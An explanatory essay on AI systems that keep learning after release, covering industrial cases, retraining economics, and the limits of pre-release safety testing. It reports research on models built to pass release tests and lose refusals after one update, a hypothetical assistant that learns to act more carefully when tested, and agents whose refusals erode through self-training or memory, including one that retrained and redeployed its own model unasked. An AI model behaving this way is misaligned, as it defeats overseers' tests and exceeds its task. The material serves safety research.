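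In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft went further with an algorithm for matching drivers and riders that updates its value estimates from live results as it runs. Behdin and colleagues credit it with millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Lyft's team admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before the global release, the company alternated between policies in live service and compared the results. This tested the learning method well under the trial's conditions, but the estimates have kept changing since.

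Other companies retrain in batches. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a system that predicts how fast AI training jobs will run on different hardware. A program retrains it every night on roughly 750,000 job attempts from the past 30 days and sets aside the latest day's attempts for testing. Each retraining produces a fixed version, and the service switches to it by changing a pointer.

*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes factory controllers in production since 2023. Each retraining cycle scores several candidate models, partly on whether operators are likely to trust them. Without that trust measure, operators reject 23% of the candidates that pass on accuracy. The developers report no safety incidents caused by the learned models, which ran under five layers of safeguards.

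Bosch, the German engineering company, has a maintenance assistant that learns through an external database instead of by changing its weights. The database holds linked facts about past faults, and staff extend it as users report gaps. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) reports that the assistant answered 10,664 questions in its first eight months on a production line. Users flagged 529 answers, and experts confirmed that 400 of them were wrong. Nobody checked the unflagged answers, so the true error rate is at least 3.75%.

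Updating the weights of maintenance models is still closer to research. Sen, Goknil and colleagues (2023) built a pipeline that learns from new sensor data while replaying selected old data. A method described on the website of MCML, a machine learning centre in Munich, and tested on data recorded at Bosch avoids storing old data by reconstructing it from the trained network.

Some experimental flight controllers are always on. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) simulates a vehicle whose controller contains three networks, which estimate effects that the controller's equations leave out. The weights of two networks jump when the commanded altitude changes and then settle. For the third, the designers added a leak called σ-modification to stop the weights drifting. In its standard form, the rule is

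Δw = γ (activation × tracking error − σ w)

where γ is the learning rate. Suppose the activation stays at 1 and a steady disturbance leaves an error of 0.01 that the network cannot remove. Without the leak the weight would grow by the same amount at every step, forever. With σ = 0.1 it stops at 0.1, where the two terms cancel. The leak also has a cost, because it pulls a correct weight towards zero even when there is no error. Like the delta rule, this rule multiplies an activation by an error, so it is not purely Hebbian.

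In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI lab had released a general-purpose language model that updates itself through everyday use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026 that Claude's memory of a user is stored in a separate database while its weights stay frozen. In May, *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* still described weight changes after release as a research topic. In November, Kongsilp (2026) tested nightly updates from user feedback in *Learning through Discernment*, but only in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights.

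| System | Status | What changes | Copies | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots with memory | In use | External store | Shared weights, a store per user | During use |
| Bosch maintenance assistant | In use | External store | Shared | As staff fill gaps |
| Factory controllers | In use since 2023 | Weights | Shared within a plant | Tested batches |
| Hardware predictor | In use | Whole model | Shared | Nightly batches |
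| Cursor Tab | In use | Weights | Shared | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Lyft matching | In use from 2021 | Value estimates | Shared | Always on |
| Kongsilp's assistant | Experiment, 2026 | Added weights | One per user | Nightly |
| Flight controller | Simulation | Weights | One per vehicle | Always on |
| Leung and colleagues' walking robots | Laboratory, 2025 | Weights, by a Hebbian rule | One per robot | Always on |

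Gradient descent makes the great majority of lasting weight changes in deployed neural networks. Lasting Hebbian updates are still mostly confined to research, on machines such as the walking robots in the last row. The practical evidence for and against continued learning therefore comes from other learning rules, and it applies to Hebbian networks only where the argument does not depend on how the weights change.

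### The case for continued learning

A frozen system can perform worse over time because the world around it changes. Behdin and colleagues list four ways this happens. The system's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommendation changes what a user likes. Equipment ages and demand shifts. The people in charge change their goals. And situations come up that no finite training could have covered. They concede that freezing works well when training has already found the best possible behaviour, as with the checkers program that has provably solved the game.

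A comparison of heat demand forecasts for Munich shows how the damage can build up. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) averaged the errors of eight kinds of model, each in two versions. One version learned from 2020 data and then stayed frozen, while the other was retrained from scratch whenever a statistical test detected a change in the data.

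| Year | Average error, frozen (kW) | Average error, retrained (kW) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 105.3 | 100.0 | 5.0% |
| 2022 | 112.7 | 101.0 | 10.4% |
| 2023 | 158.7 | 134.1 | 15.5% |
| 2024 | 150.2 | 120.1 | 20.0% |

The frozen models' error grew by 43% over the period and the retrained models' error by 20%, so stale weights don't account for all of the frozen models' increase.

Sudden changes can do more harm. In *Staying Alive* (2025), a simulated valve leak raised a frozen network's error from 0.20 to 1.08, and about 1.6 seconds of further training brought it back to 0.20. A loss of condenser efficiency raised the error only to 0.23. Retraining helps if the network's only job is prediction. But a leaking valve needs repair, and a network that adapts within seconds removes the rise in error that might have alerted someone.

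Updating a poor model can also leave it inaccurate. *Predictive Repair Management Using a Multi-Head Attention Transformer and Online Learning* (2026) took a network trained on vehicle repairs from 2013 to 2020 and trained it further on four months of data from 2021. Its accuracy in predicting repair times over the next four months rose from 19.55% to 34.08%, so about two in three predictions were still wrong.

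All three results support updating, but none requires continuous updates. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a form of continued learning, but object that people usually decide when it happens, so performance falls between updates and the system cannot act on what it has just observed. Insurers have reasons to prefer periodic retraining. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) considers only this approach, partly because frequent changes are hard to implement in a highly regulated industry, and cites evidence that less frequent retraining can preserve forecast accuracy.

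In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a safety argument for continued training in low-stakes settings, where no single decision or small group of decisions can do much harm. If developers keep scoring the system's decisions and training on the scores, bad behaviour earns low scores and training corrects it before the harm adds up. Developers then don't have to guarantee good behaviour in every situation beforehand.

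Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, and a change in its surroundings raises its error rate from 1% to 6%. If training corrects this in two days, the change causes 1,000 extra errors. At $1 each, they cost $1,000, whereas a frozen system would go on making 500 extra errors a day. But if one error in 10,000 costs $10 million, the same 1,000 errors have an expected cost of $1 million, and correcting the system afterwards is no longer good enough.

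The argument also depends on a score that reflects what people want. A plain Hebbian rule has no such score, so only a rule with a reward or error signal could correct mistakes this way, and its corrections would be only as good as that signal.

### Learning the wrong lessons

Kongsilp's experiments show what happens when that signal is unreliable. Each simulated assistant was a frozen language model with an adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. Each day it attempted 30 tasks for a simulated user. That night, gradient descent trained the adapter on the attempts a judge had accepted, and the assistant used the updated adapter the next day. There were 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year.

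When the model judged its own work, it improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp therefore trained a separate network to read the user's reaction. The second version of this network passed its checks, mistaking only 2.9% of negative reactions for positive ones. But in the shopping simulation it took polite thanks after a failed attempt for approval, and three of five assistants collapsed after learning from these mislabeled failures on the first night. A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, it kept four of five assistants close to the results of training on true outcomes. But clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 these assistants had declined to the level of those that judged themselves.

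A customer service simulation exposed a different weakness. The customer saw the conversation but not the database that showed whether the task had succeeded. The network interpreted the customer's reactions correctly, yet 80% of the lessons came from failed tasks for which the customer had thanked the assistant. Interpreting the customer's words better could not have fixed this, because the customer did not know the outcome.

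Across the 97 two-week shopping runs, the share of failures among the lessons correlated strongly with the final result (rank correlation −0.81). The users were simulated and the models small, so the speed of the decline may differ elsewhere. Kongsilp tested the assistants regularly on separate tasks but put each new adapter into use whatever the result. Going back to the previous night's adapter, a basic safeguard, would probably have stopped the sudden collapses. A slow decline is harder to catch because each night's loss can be smaller than the normal variation between tests.

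Transformer argues that people could easily teach a chatbot racism if it updated its weights after every piece of feedback, and that enough updates from well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. A few users of a shared model could change everyone's responses. Giving each user a separate copy would prevent this, but a user could then gradually weaken the safeguards in a copy that nobody else sees.

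Behdin and colleagues reply that frozen systems are not safe either, since they degrade or need human intervention. This is a good objection to leaving a system frozen for years in a changing world, but a weaker one to freezing the weights between tested releases, because the intervention is then planned. They also limit their argument to systems with a trustworthy reward signal, and warn that a failing sensor can corrupt learning, much as Kongsilp's polite customers did.

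Errors that are rare or slow to appear may never show up in user feedback. A patient who never connects a medical assistant's harmful advice with a later illness may thank the assistant for it. Training on that feedback would make the assistant more likely to repeat the advice.

### What decides between them

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposes updating a model when leaving it stale is expected to cost more than updating it. Suppose a frozen model's daily loss grows by $100 each day after its last update. After d days the total loss is about 50 × d² dollars. If training and testing a new version costs $5,000, the loss reaches that amount after ten days. If faster drift makes the daily loss grow ten times as quickly, it takes about three days. If the drift is unchanged but training and testing costs $500,000, it takes 100 days.

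The cost of intervening should include the risk that a bad update passes the tests. If this happens with one update in 100 and causes $1 million of damage, the expected cost of each update rises by $10,000, and the ten days become 17. The calculation also requires knowing how fast performance falls, which a developer can measure only if reliable outcomes keep coming in. When outcomes arrive late, the developer has to time updates more cautiously. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) found that, under delayed feedback, a cautious learned policy beat a fixed schedule with the same number of updates.

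Always-on learning makes most sense when a tested release would come too late, or when errors are minor, visible and easy to reverse. If an aircraft's control surfaces are damaged, its controller has to adapt before a new version could be tested. Errors there are serious, but the controller gets an accurate error signal many times a second, and designers can limit how far its weights move. Errors in code completion matter less because a programmer sees each suggestion and can reject it.

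General-purpose assistants are a poor fit for either case because their users often cannot tell whether an answer is right, and some mistakes are serious. For now, it is better to freeze their weights between tested releases and let them adapt only within the conversation and through a store of information that people can read and correct.

Such a store still needs testing. *ESCROW* (2026) replayed two months of feedback to an office agent that revises its own written rules, adding 210 cases in each of four rounds. Without earlier cases to check new revisions against, the system's pass rate on old cases fell from 0.857 to 0.7, because later revisions brought back failures that earlier ones had fixed.

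## What does a test before release show about a system that goes on changing?

If a network's weights change after release, the results of earlier tests hold only if the updates don't change the tested behaviour. It may be impossible to tell from the network's outputs at release whether the updates will change it, as an example with two tiny networks shows.

### Two networks with the same answers

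Two networks each have one input, one hidden unit and one output, and each unit multiplies what it receives by a weight. The first network has weights of 1 and 1, and the second has weights of 10 and 0.1, so both return any input unchanged. Both then receive an input of 1 and make one Hebbian update with a learning rate of 0.1. In the first network the hidden activation is 1, so each weight grows by 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1. In the second the hidden activation is 10, so each weight grows by 0.1 × 1 × 10 = 1.

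| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at release | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Output for an input of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after one update | 1.1 and 1.1 | 11 and 1.1 |
| Output for an input of 1 | 1.21 | 12.1 |

A tester who can only feed in inputs and read outputs cannot tell these networks apart before the update, however many inputs they try. Any network with weights c and 1/c returns its input unchanged at release and gives 1.1 + 0.11c² after the update, so whoever chooses c can make the later output as large as they like.

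Reading the weights would reveal the difference, and so would trying an update on a copy. Some plastic networks also can't differ in this way. If a network divides each layer's weights by the largest one, as many controllers for walking robots do, both networks end up with weights of 1 and 1. Oja's rule doesn't help, because it would leave the first network unchanged and send the second one's output to about −97. If each connection has its own plasticity coefficients, two copies with identical weights but different coefficients also give identical answers until the first update.

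Researchers have known about the gradient descent version of this problem for years. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) gives an example of two networks that compute the same function before a single gradient update and very different functions after it. The effect also occurs with nonlinear units. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) explains that in networks whose units turn negative sums into zero, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves every output unchanged but generally changes how the network trains.

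### Hair-trigger alignment

Bakman and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about safety tests, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They start from a list of forbidden pairs, each pairing an input with an output the model must never give for it, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and a usable answer. They call a model aligned if it avoids every pair on the list, and robustly aligned for a given set of training examples if it still does so after one gradient step on those examples, whatever the size of the step. This is a weak requirement, since a model that fails after one step can hardly be trusted after thousands.

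The theorem is that no test based only on inputs and outputs can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited questions. It holds for any list of forbidden pairs and any training examples, except in special cases, such as when the model already makes no error on the examples, so the training step changes nothing.

For any robust model, the proof constructs a fragile model that gives the same answers. It replaces the robust model's last layer with two layers, W₂W₁, and inserts a matrix A and its inverse between them. Since W₂A⁻¹AW₁ equals W₂W₁, the outputs stay the same. But the weights are different, so gradient descent changes them differently. The last step is to find an A for which the fragile model gives a forbidden output after the update.

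In the tiny networks, A is just the number c. Suppose the training example has an input of 1 and a correct output of 0, and the step size is 0.1. After one gradient step, the output for an input of 1 is

1.01 − 0.1 × (c² + 1/c²)

With c = 1 this is 0.81, a sensible move from 1 towards 0. With c = 10 it is −8.99. If −1 were the forbidden output, a c of about 4.48 would produce it. With one hidden unit, no choice of c gives more than 0.81, but with two or more the construction can reach any value.

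The theorem proves that fragile twins exist but not that they are common, and a tester who knows how a developer trained a model may have good reason to believe that it isn't one. Larger models can contain more concealed behavior. The construction in a second theorem needs only one more hidden unit than the number of forbidden answers it conceals. Bakman and colleagues checked this by hiding random sequences in a language model that would produce them only after an update. The number of sequences they could hide grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights they allowed to change.

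They also deliberately built fragile versions of two language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, and compared them with the ordinary versions. They tested whether each model gave safe answers to harmful requests, answered trivia questions truthfully, and kept quiet about invented people whose details it was supposed to have forgotten. Then they made a single gradient step on 32 harmless examples and repeated the tests. These are some of the results for the smaller model:

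| Model and update | Safe answers to harmful requests | Correct trivia answers | Private facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before | 97.5% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary, after one step on general instructions | 97.3% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Fragile, before | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0% |
| Fragile, after one step on the same instructions | 8.5% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Fragile, after one step on other instructions from that collection | 9.4% | 8.1% | 100% |
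| Fragile, after one step on a different collection | 22.3% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Fragile, after one step on school mathematics | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0% |

The last row shows that trying out an update before release can fail to expose a fragile model. A tester who had used mathematics problems would have passed this one. Further harmless training did not repair it. After 200 steps on general instructions, it still gave safe answers to only 19% to 32% of the harmful requests, depending on the examples.

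These results show that someone could deliberately get a dangerous model past release tests, but not that developers produce such models by accident. The ordinary versions hardly changed after one step, and Bakman and colleagues leave open whether extreme fragility ever arises in normal training. They suspect that milder forms might arise, such as a loss of safe behaviour after many harmless updates, and other researchers have measured such losses.

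The fragile language models also scored slightly differently from the ordinary ones at release, so a thorough enough test might tell them apart. Bakman and colleagues reply that a builder could train the model to pass any test known in advance. That reply does not apply to a secret test, although the fragile models did pass tests on questions they had not seen.

The theorem covers gradient descent, and nobody has proved the same for Hebbian rules. The two networks with weights c and 1/c are only an analogy, though a fairly close one, because both cases rely on many sets of weights giving the same outputs. But Bakman and colleagues' twin is built for a particular update, while a plastic network learns from whatever its users give it, which a saboteur can only guess.

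### What release tests take for granted

Release tests assume that the model will stay the same, and continued learning breaks that assumption even without sabotage. In his post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez describes the problem from the point of view of a government safety institute, whose report on a model is accurate only until the model changes.

Barez imagines a coding assistant that refuses, in testing, to write malicious software, and then learns from its users for six months. Some are security researchers, whose legitimate questions teach it more about attacks than it knew at release. Others object to its refusals, saying they are security professionals. Most are telling the truth, so a model trained on user satisfaction learns that complying usually has good results, and it refuses less often even though no one has attacked it. It might also learn to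 recognise the formal style of test questions and behave more carefully in response, in which case later tests would show only how it behaves when tested.

The example is hypothetical, and Barez does not measure how fast any of this would happen. The second change also needs a signal of user satisfaction, which a plain Hebbian rule lacks. Such a rule could still gradually weaken a refusal. If the network sometimes complies with a kind of request, the rule strengthens the connections that were active at the time, which makes the network more likely to comply next time.

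In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 talk updated in 2026, the researcher Stephanie Chan compares model cards, the documents in which developers report a model's test results, to nutrition labels. They describe the model at release, and the results may not hold if it then changes. Chan adds that the reinforcement learning that teaches large models to behave well is too expensive to repeat over and over. A developer therefore could not rerun it after each update to correct drift in the model's behaviour.

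### Is occasional retesting enough?

Developers can test a system again after it changes, as they already do when they release a new version. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes a procedure in which developers collect past failures into a permanent set of tests, block any update that makes the results worse, release the rest to a small share of traffic first, and go back to the old version if something goes wrong. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that the test should cover the complete system, including its memory and tools, and should not reuse the scores developers used to choose the update.

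Checking each new version before release is a good approach for one shared model that changes in batches. Cursor Tab gets a new version about every two hours, so its developers have only about a dozen candidates a day to check. They still have to measure the right thing. According to *ContinualDrive*, none of the three earlier driving benchmarks it compares itself with scored updates against the model in use at the start or counted the situations that an update made worse.

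Testing every version becomes difficult when each user has a separate copy, or when copies change all the time. Chan asks her audience to imagine that each of the 500 largest American companies has its own model, updated every minute, which makes 720,000 updates a day. To show with 95% confidence that a model gives a harmful answer to fewer than 1 in 1,000 questions of a given kind, a tester needs about 3,000 questions in a row without a harmful answer. At one second per question, that takes 50 minutes. Testing every update would keep 25,000 machines busy, and each result would describe a version that was already 50 updates old.

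In her other scenario, half of the world's adults, roughly 3 billion people, each have a personal assistant. If each copy changed once a night, the same test would need about 100 million machines. If the test wrongly flagged 1 healthy copy in 1,000, there would be about 3 million false alarms to investigate every morning.

Testing a random sample takes much less work than testing every copy. A developer who tested 3,000 copies chosen at random and found nothing wrong could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 copy in 1,000 had gone bad. That would help the developer decide whether to stop the whole service, but with 3 billion copies in use, up to 3 million could still be bad, and the developer wouldn't know which ones.

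A system that goes on learning during a test learns from the test. Both Chan and Barez warn that a model tested repeatedly may adapt to the tests instead of becoming safer, especially if the results feed back into its training. The test set also has to grow. The Alan Turing Institute's *Continual Learning Stability Testing* notes that thorough testing means keeping data for every task the system has learned so far. A fraud detector, for example, has to be tested on old kinds of fraud as well as new ones, or nobody will notice when it forgets the old ones.

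Metamorphic testing, which Chan suggests, can reduce some of the burden. It checks that related inputs get matching outputs, so it does not need a correct answer for each one. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic law the same way by day and by night, and a tester can check this even after the law has changed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises the possibility of a small amount of corrective training every day before a model goes back into service. That might keep behaviour close to where it started, but it requires a training run for every copy, and somebody still has to check that the correction worked.

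Retesting also detects a change only after it has happened. If a copy becomes dangerous in the morning and is not tested until midnight, its user is exposed to the danger all day.

### Testing the whole course of learning

Since nobody can test every version, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that testers should study a system's trajectory, the path that its weights, memories and behaviour take as it learns. The aim is to find out, before release, which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how likely each is, and then to predict how a particular copy will change.

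The first part takes place in a sandbox, a controlled environment in which many copies of the system go through long periods of simulated use. Testers can write the inputs, which may include deliberate attacks. They can also have simulated users respond to the system's actions, or let the system choose what to do next. The system receives feedback and learns as it would after release. At regular intervals, the testers switch learning off, measure what the system can do and what it tends to do, and switch learning on again.

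Kongsilp's simulated assistants are a small example of this approach. They also show how much a test's findings depend on the simulation. The shopping and customer service runs exposed different weaknesses, so a tester who had run only one would have missed a problem.

The second part is forecasting. Each sandbox run provides many examples of a system's state, the inputs that followed and the behaviour testers then measured. A separate model can learn from these examples to predict behaviour from the current state and upcoming inputs. After release, it would monitor each copy and warn of trouble early enough for someone to step in. Pacchiardi and colleagues also want it to report the uncertainty of its predictions and flag copies that are becoming harder to predict.

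Forecasting of this kind can take little compute. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), a trained forecaster reads one piece of a model's reasoning and predicts properties of the model's behaviour, such as how consistent its answers would be if it ran again. The forecaster needs a single pass over the text, whereas measuring these properties directly takes many new runs of the model. But the model being forecast was frozen, so the work doesn't show that forecasts stay accurate while weights change.

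A sandbox would not reliably catch a model that a single training step can break, either. The fragile language models broke after a step on general instructions but not after a step on school mathematics, so a sandbox that used only mathematics could have missed the problem.

### What happens when testers switch learning off

Testers pause learning so that the test doesn't change the system they are measuring. This makes little difference for a language model that learns overnight, because its weights are fixed during the day. For a plastic network, pausing learning can give the wrong answer. The oscillating runner of Dittrich and colleagues ran well with its updates on, but would have looked helpless in a test with learning paused.

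Pausing the weight updates during a test can also lead a tester to think a network is steadier than it is in use. *Theory of Coupled Neuronal-Synaptic Dynamics* (Clark and Abbott, 2023) analyses a network in which every unit connects to every other. Each weight has a fixed random part and a Hebbian part, which follows the product of the two units' activations and fades when they are inactive. Under strong Hebbian plasticity the activity can be chaotic, meaning that it never settles or repeats and that tiny differences grow quickly. If the updates stop, the activity settles close to its state at that moment, and if they restart, the chaos resumes.

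A safer method is to copy the system, leave learning on in the copy during the test, and then delete the copy. The copy will change a little as it answers, which makes the result slightly less precise, but the result describes the system as people use it. If the two kinds of test give different results, the network's behaviour depends on its updates.

### Small differences that grow

Pacchiardi and colleagues name two obstacles that could defeat their proposal, one of which is sensitivity to small differences. A forecast works only if similar systems with similar experiences end up behaving similarly, and chaotic systems don't. If the difference between two copies doubles every day, a difference of one part in a million becomes as large as the measured quantity in about 20 days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 10 days. Weather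 forecasters face the same limit, although they know the equations well.

Hebbian updates can create this sensitivity to small disturbances. Clark and Abbott added a tiny disturbance to simulated networks and measured how quickly the disturbed and undisturbed versions moved apart. In some networks that would have fallen silent without plasticity, Hebbian updates sustained chaotic activity. In a network of 10,000 units, the Hebbian part of a weight is typically about a hundredth of the size of the random part, so someone watching individual weights might not notice it. These small changes have a large effect only because many weights change in a coordinated way.

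The networks in this study were random and had no task, and their Hebbian changes faded almost as fast as the activity did. The study therefore shows that Hebbian plasticity can cause chaos, but not that it would do so in a trained controller. In Dittrich and colleagues' networks, the weights often settled or followed a regular cycle, and both are much easier to forecast than chaos.

Small differences can change a model's results even when it isn't learning. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran the language model Qwen3-32B twice on the same programming task, set to always pick the most likely next token. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens and differed at the 94th, and one succeeded while the other failed. In a frozen model, this difference wouldn't carry over to the next task. If the model learned from the task, one copy would store a success and the other a failure, so they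 would start the next task slightly further apart.

### More than one place to end up

The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, and testers see only the ones that their sandbox runs reach. In a Hopfield network, for example, a run that starts near one stored pattern does not reveal the others.

A tester could easily misjudge Clark and Abbott's model. In one range of settings, the network can either fall silent or remain chaotically active, but nearly all random starting states lead to silence. A tester who tried only random starts would have concluded that the network was harmlessly quiet. To find the active state, Clark and Abbott had to start with a more strongly connected network, which was already active, and weaken its connections step by step. With stronger plasticity, the number of stable resting states grows exponentially with the size of the network. In the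 extreme case, every combination of high and low units is a stable state, which gives more than 10³⁰ states for only 100 units.

Evidence from language models is thinner. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found that when a model with 8 billion weights was trained with different random seeds, some runs became stuck in a failed state, while the rest escaped it and did as well as the best runs of that kind in the study. The paper interprets these outcomes as two attractors but, with only six samples, calls this a hypothesis. In *AhaBench* (2026), an agent went through the same simulated business year five times. It recovered from early losses in three runs and went bankrupt in two. The average final balance was a profit of $495, which describes none of the five runs well, so testers who report only an average can hide the most important outcome.

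Adding sandbox runs improves the chance of catching a rare failure, but only slowly. Suppose ordinary use leads 1 copy in 1,000 to a dangerous state. There would be a 90% chance that none of 100 sandbox runs reached that state. A 95% chance of catching it at least once would take about 3,000 runs, each covering months of simulated use. If a million users each had a copy, about 1,000 copies would end up in the dangerous state. An attacker raises the risk further, because they can look for a rare sequence of inputs that leads there and use it on purpose, and the copy may stay in that state long after the attack ends.

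Two runs that drift apart are enough to show that a system is sensitive, and one run that ends badly is enough to show that it has a bad attractor. Proving that it has neither problem would require knowing every state the system could reach. Pacchiardi and colleagues present both problems as plausible, but not established, for language models that learn in use. They want testers to start measuring them in current systems, which already change through long conversations and stored notes, before developers release models whose weights also change.

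## Does safe behaviour survive continued weight change?

In language models, safe behaviour often survives continued weight change only in part. Further training on other material usually weakens a model's refusals, even when the material is harmless. The loss ranges from a few percentage points to nearly every refusal of a given kind. All the experiments below that changed a language model's weights used gradient descent, so extending their findings to a plain Hebbian rule needs a separate argument.

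### Harmless training and lost refusals

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to improve it at one job. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could make a language model less safe even when the person doing it meant no harm. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes how entirely harmless examples can wear away safe behaviour, and how a few harmful examples mixed in with harmless ones can damage it drastically.

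A single unit can show how harmless examples might do this. Suppose its activation is the probability that a system complies with a request. One input is 1 for every request and has a weight of 2. Another is 1 only for harmful requests and has a weight of −5. The unit turns the sum s of its weighted inputs into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The sum is 2 for a harmless request, so the system complies 88% of the time, and −3 for a harmful one, so it complies 5% of the time.

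Suppose we then train the unit on only harmless requests, with "comply" as the correct answer. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent adds 0.1 × (1 − activation) to the first weight for each request. The second weight doesn't change because its input is zero. After 500 requests, the first weight is about 4, and the system complies with 98% of harmless requests and 27% of harmful ones.

The damage occurs because the first weight affects both kinds of request. Real models have the same problem on a larger scale because no barrier separates the weights that hold safety training from those that later learning changes, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. *Unforgotten Safety* finds that the loss of safe behaviour closely resembles catastrophic forgetting, which suggests that some remedies for forgetting might also protect refusals.

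*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that the training examples with the largest gradients weaken a model's safety most and push it back towards its behaviour before safety training. Examples with moderate gradients let the model learn the new task with little loss of safety. Large gradients generally come from examples where the model's answer is far from the one in the training data, so the examples most novel to the model may also be the riskiest.

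Narrow training can also change behaviour well outside its subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. They had chosen the bad examples deliberately. A system that learns in use might meet such examples by accident, but the experiment doesn't show how often.

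### Models that train on their own tasks

In fine-tuning, a person chooses the examples. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that improve themselves with people choosing few or none of the examples. It uses "misevolution" for cases in which this process leads to unintended harmful behaviour.

Shao and colleagues' main experiment on weights used models trained with Absolute Zero. In this method, a model writes its own coding problems and solves them, and a computer runs the code to check the results. The model earns rewards for setting problems it can learn from and for solving them correctly. Shao and colleagues compared four such models with their versions before self-training, using three sets of harmful requests and one set of requests for malicious code.

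| Starting model | HarmBench (400 requests), safe answers | HEx-PHI (300), safe answers | SALAD-Bench (about 21,000), safe answers | RedCode-Gen (160), refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not tested |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not tested |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
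| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 scores fell. Any one of the smaller drops could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain them all. Scores on the general collections fell by 3 to 12 points. On malicious code, the smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests to refusing one. That pattern fits the one-unit example, because training on code would mostly raise compliance with requests for code.

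Before self-training, the four base models already gave unsafe answers to between 18% and 45% of the requests in the general collections, and such models have had little training in refusing requests. So the table mostly shows weak safety behaviour getting weaker. In the same study, a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 that its developers had already trained to follow instructions also became less safe after training on planning tasks generated by language models.

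Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero on the two smaller models for 200 steps and repeated the HarmBench test every 10 steps. The share of safe answers fell gradually over the run. They published a fitted curve without the individual scores.

The smaller base model's HarmBench score fell by 4.5 points, from 64.0% to 59.5%. If that fall were spread evenly over 200 steps, the loss at each check would be about one safe answer in 400, which is easy to miss. The loss was also harder to reverse than to cause, as extra safety training raised the score only to 62.75%.

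SEAgent, an agent that operates ordinary computer programs through the mouse and keyboard, showed a clearer change. It practises on tasks that a second program sets, and the tasks get harder as it improves. Shao and colleagues tested it on 140 risky situations before and after this practice. The share in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, the share rose from 18.2% to 71.4%.

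In one case, a user asked for a horrific picture in an otherwise normal video, to frighten people on social media. The original agent refused, but after self-training it opened an image editor and began the task.

Part of the rise in completed actions could reflect skill, since a more capable agent finishes more tasks of every kind, including unsafe ones. But a separate measure, in which another model judged whether the agent had meant to take the unsafe action, also got worse in most categories. Greater skill also wouldn't explain why the agent refused less often. Each category has only about 14 cases, and not all of them got worse. In tests involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out, unsafe completions fell from 44.4% to 12.5%.

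An agent can retrain its own model without being built to do so. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from September 2026, researchers asked a coding agent to fix an application that was giving wrong answers. The same model ran both the application and the agent. The agent retrained that model and deployed the new version, although its instructions did not mention training. It could do this because the researchers had given it the weights, the training tools and the means of deployment. They also showed that this kind of retraining could remove a learned refusal from every service that shared the model.

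### When only the memory changes

The largest fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues found occurred without any change to the weights. A coding agent based on a model with 480 billion weights worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and kept notes on the strategies that worked. With those notes in its input, it refused 54.4% of the requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. The share of requests for which it produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

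This differs from misevolution of the weights because removing the notes puts the model back where it started. The agent's general instructions also changed between the two measurements, from one sentence to a longer version that included several lines urging it to use past successes to complete the current task, which may account for some of the fall. Telling the agent to treat the notes as reference material raised refusals to 66.9%.

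Changes through memory can also be sudden, unlike the gradual loss in the 200-step experiment. In a simulated customer service job lasting 100 rounds, an agent that kept a record of its ratings behaved safely until about round 60, when it received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund. From then on, it tended to give refunds whatever the request.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) found similar failures in agents that were built on three recent models and could rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. Their method searches for tasks on which the changing agent fails and an unchanged copy stays safe. It therefore shows that such failures exist and come from the changes, but it cannot show how common they are in ordinary use.

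### Could a model's goals change?

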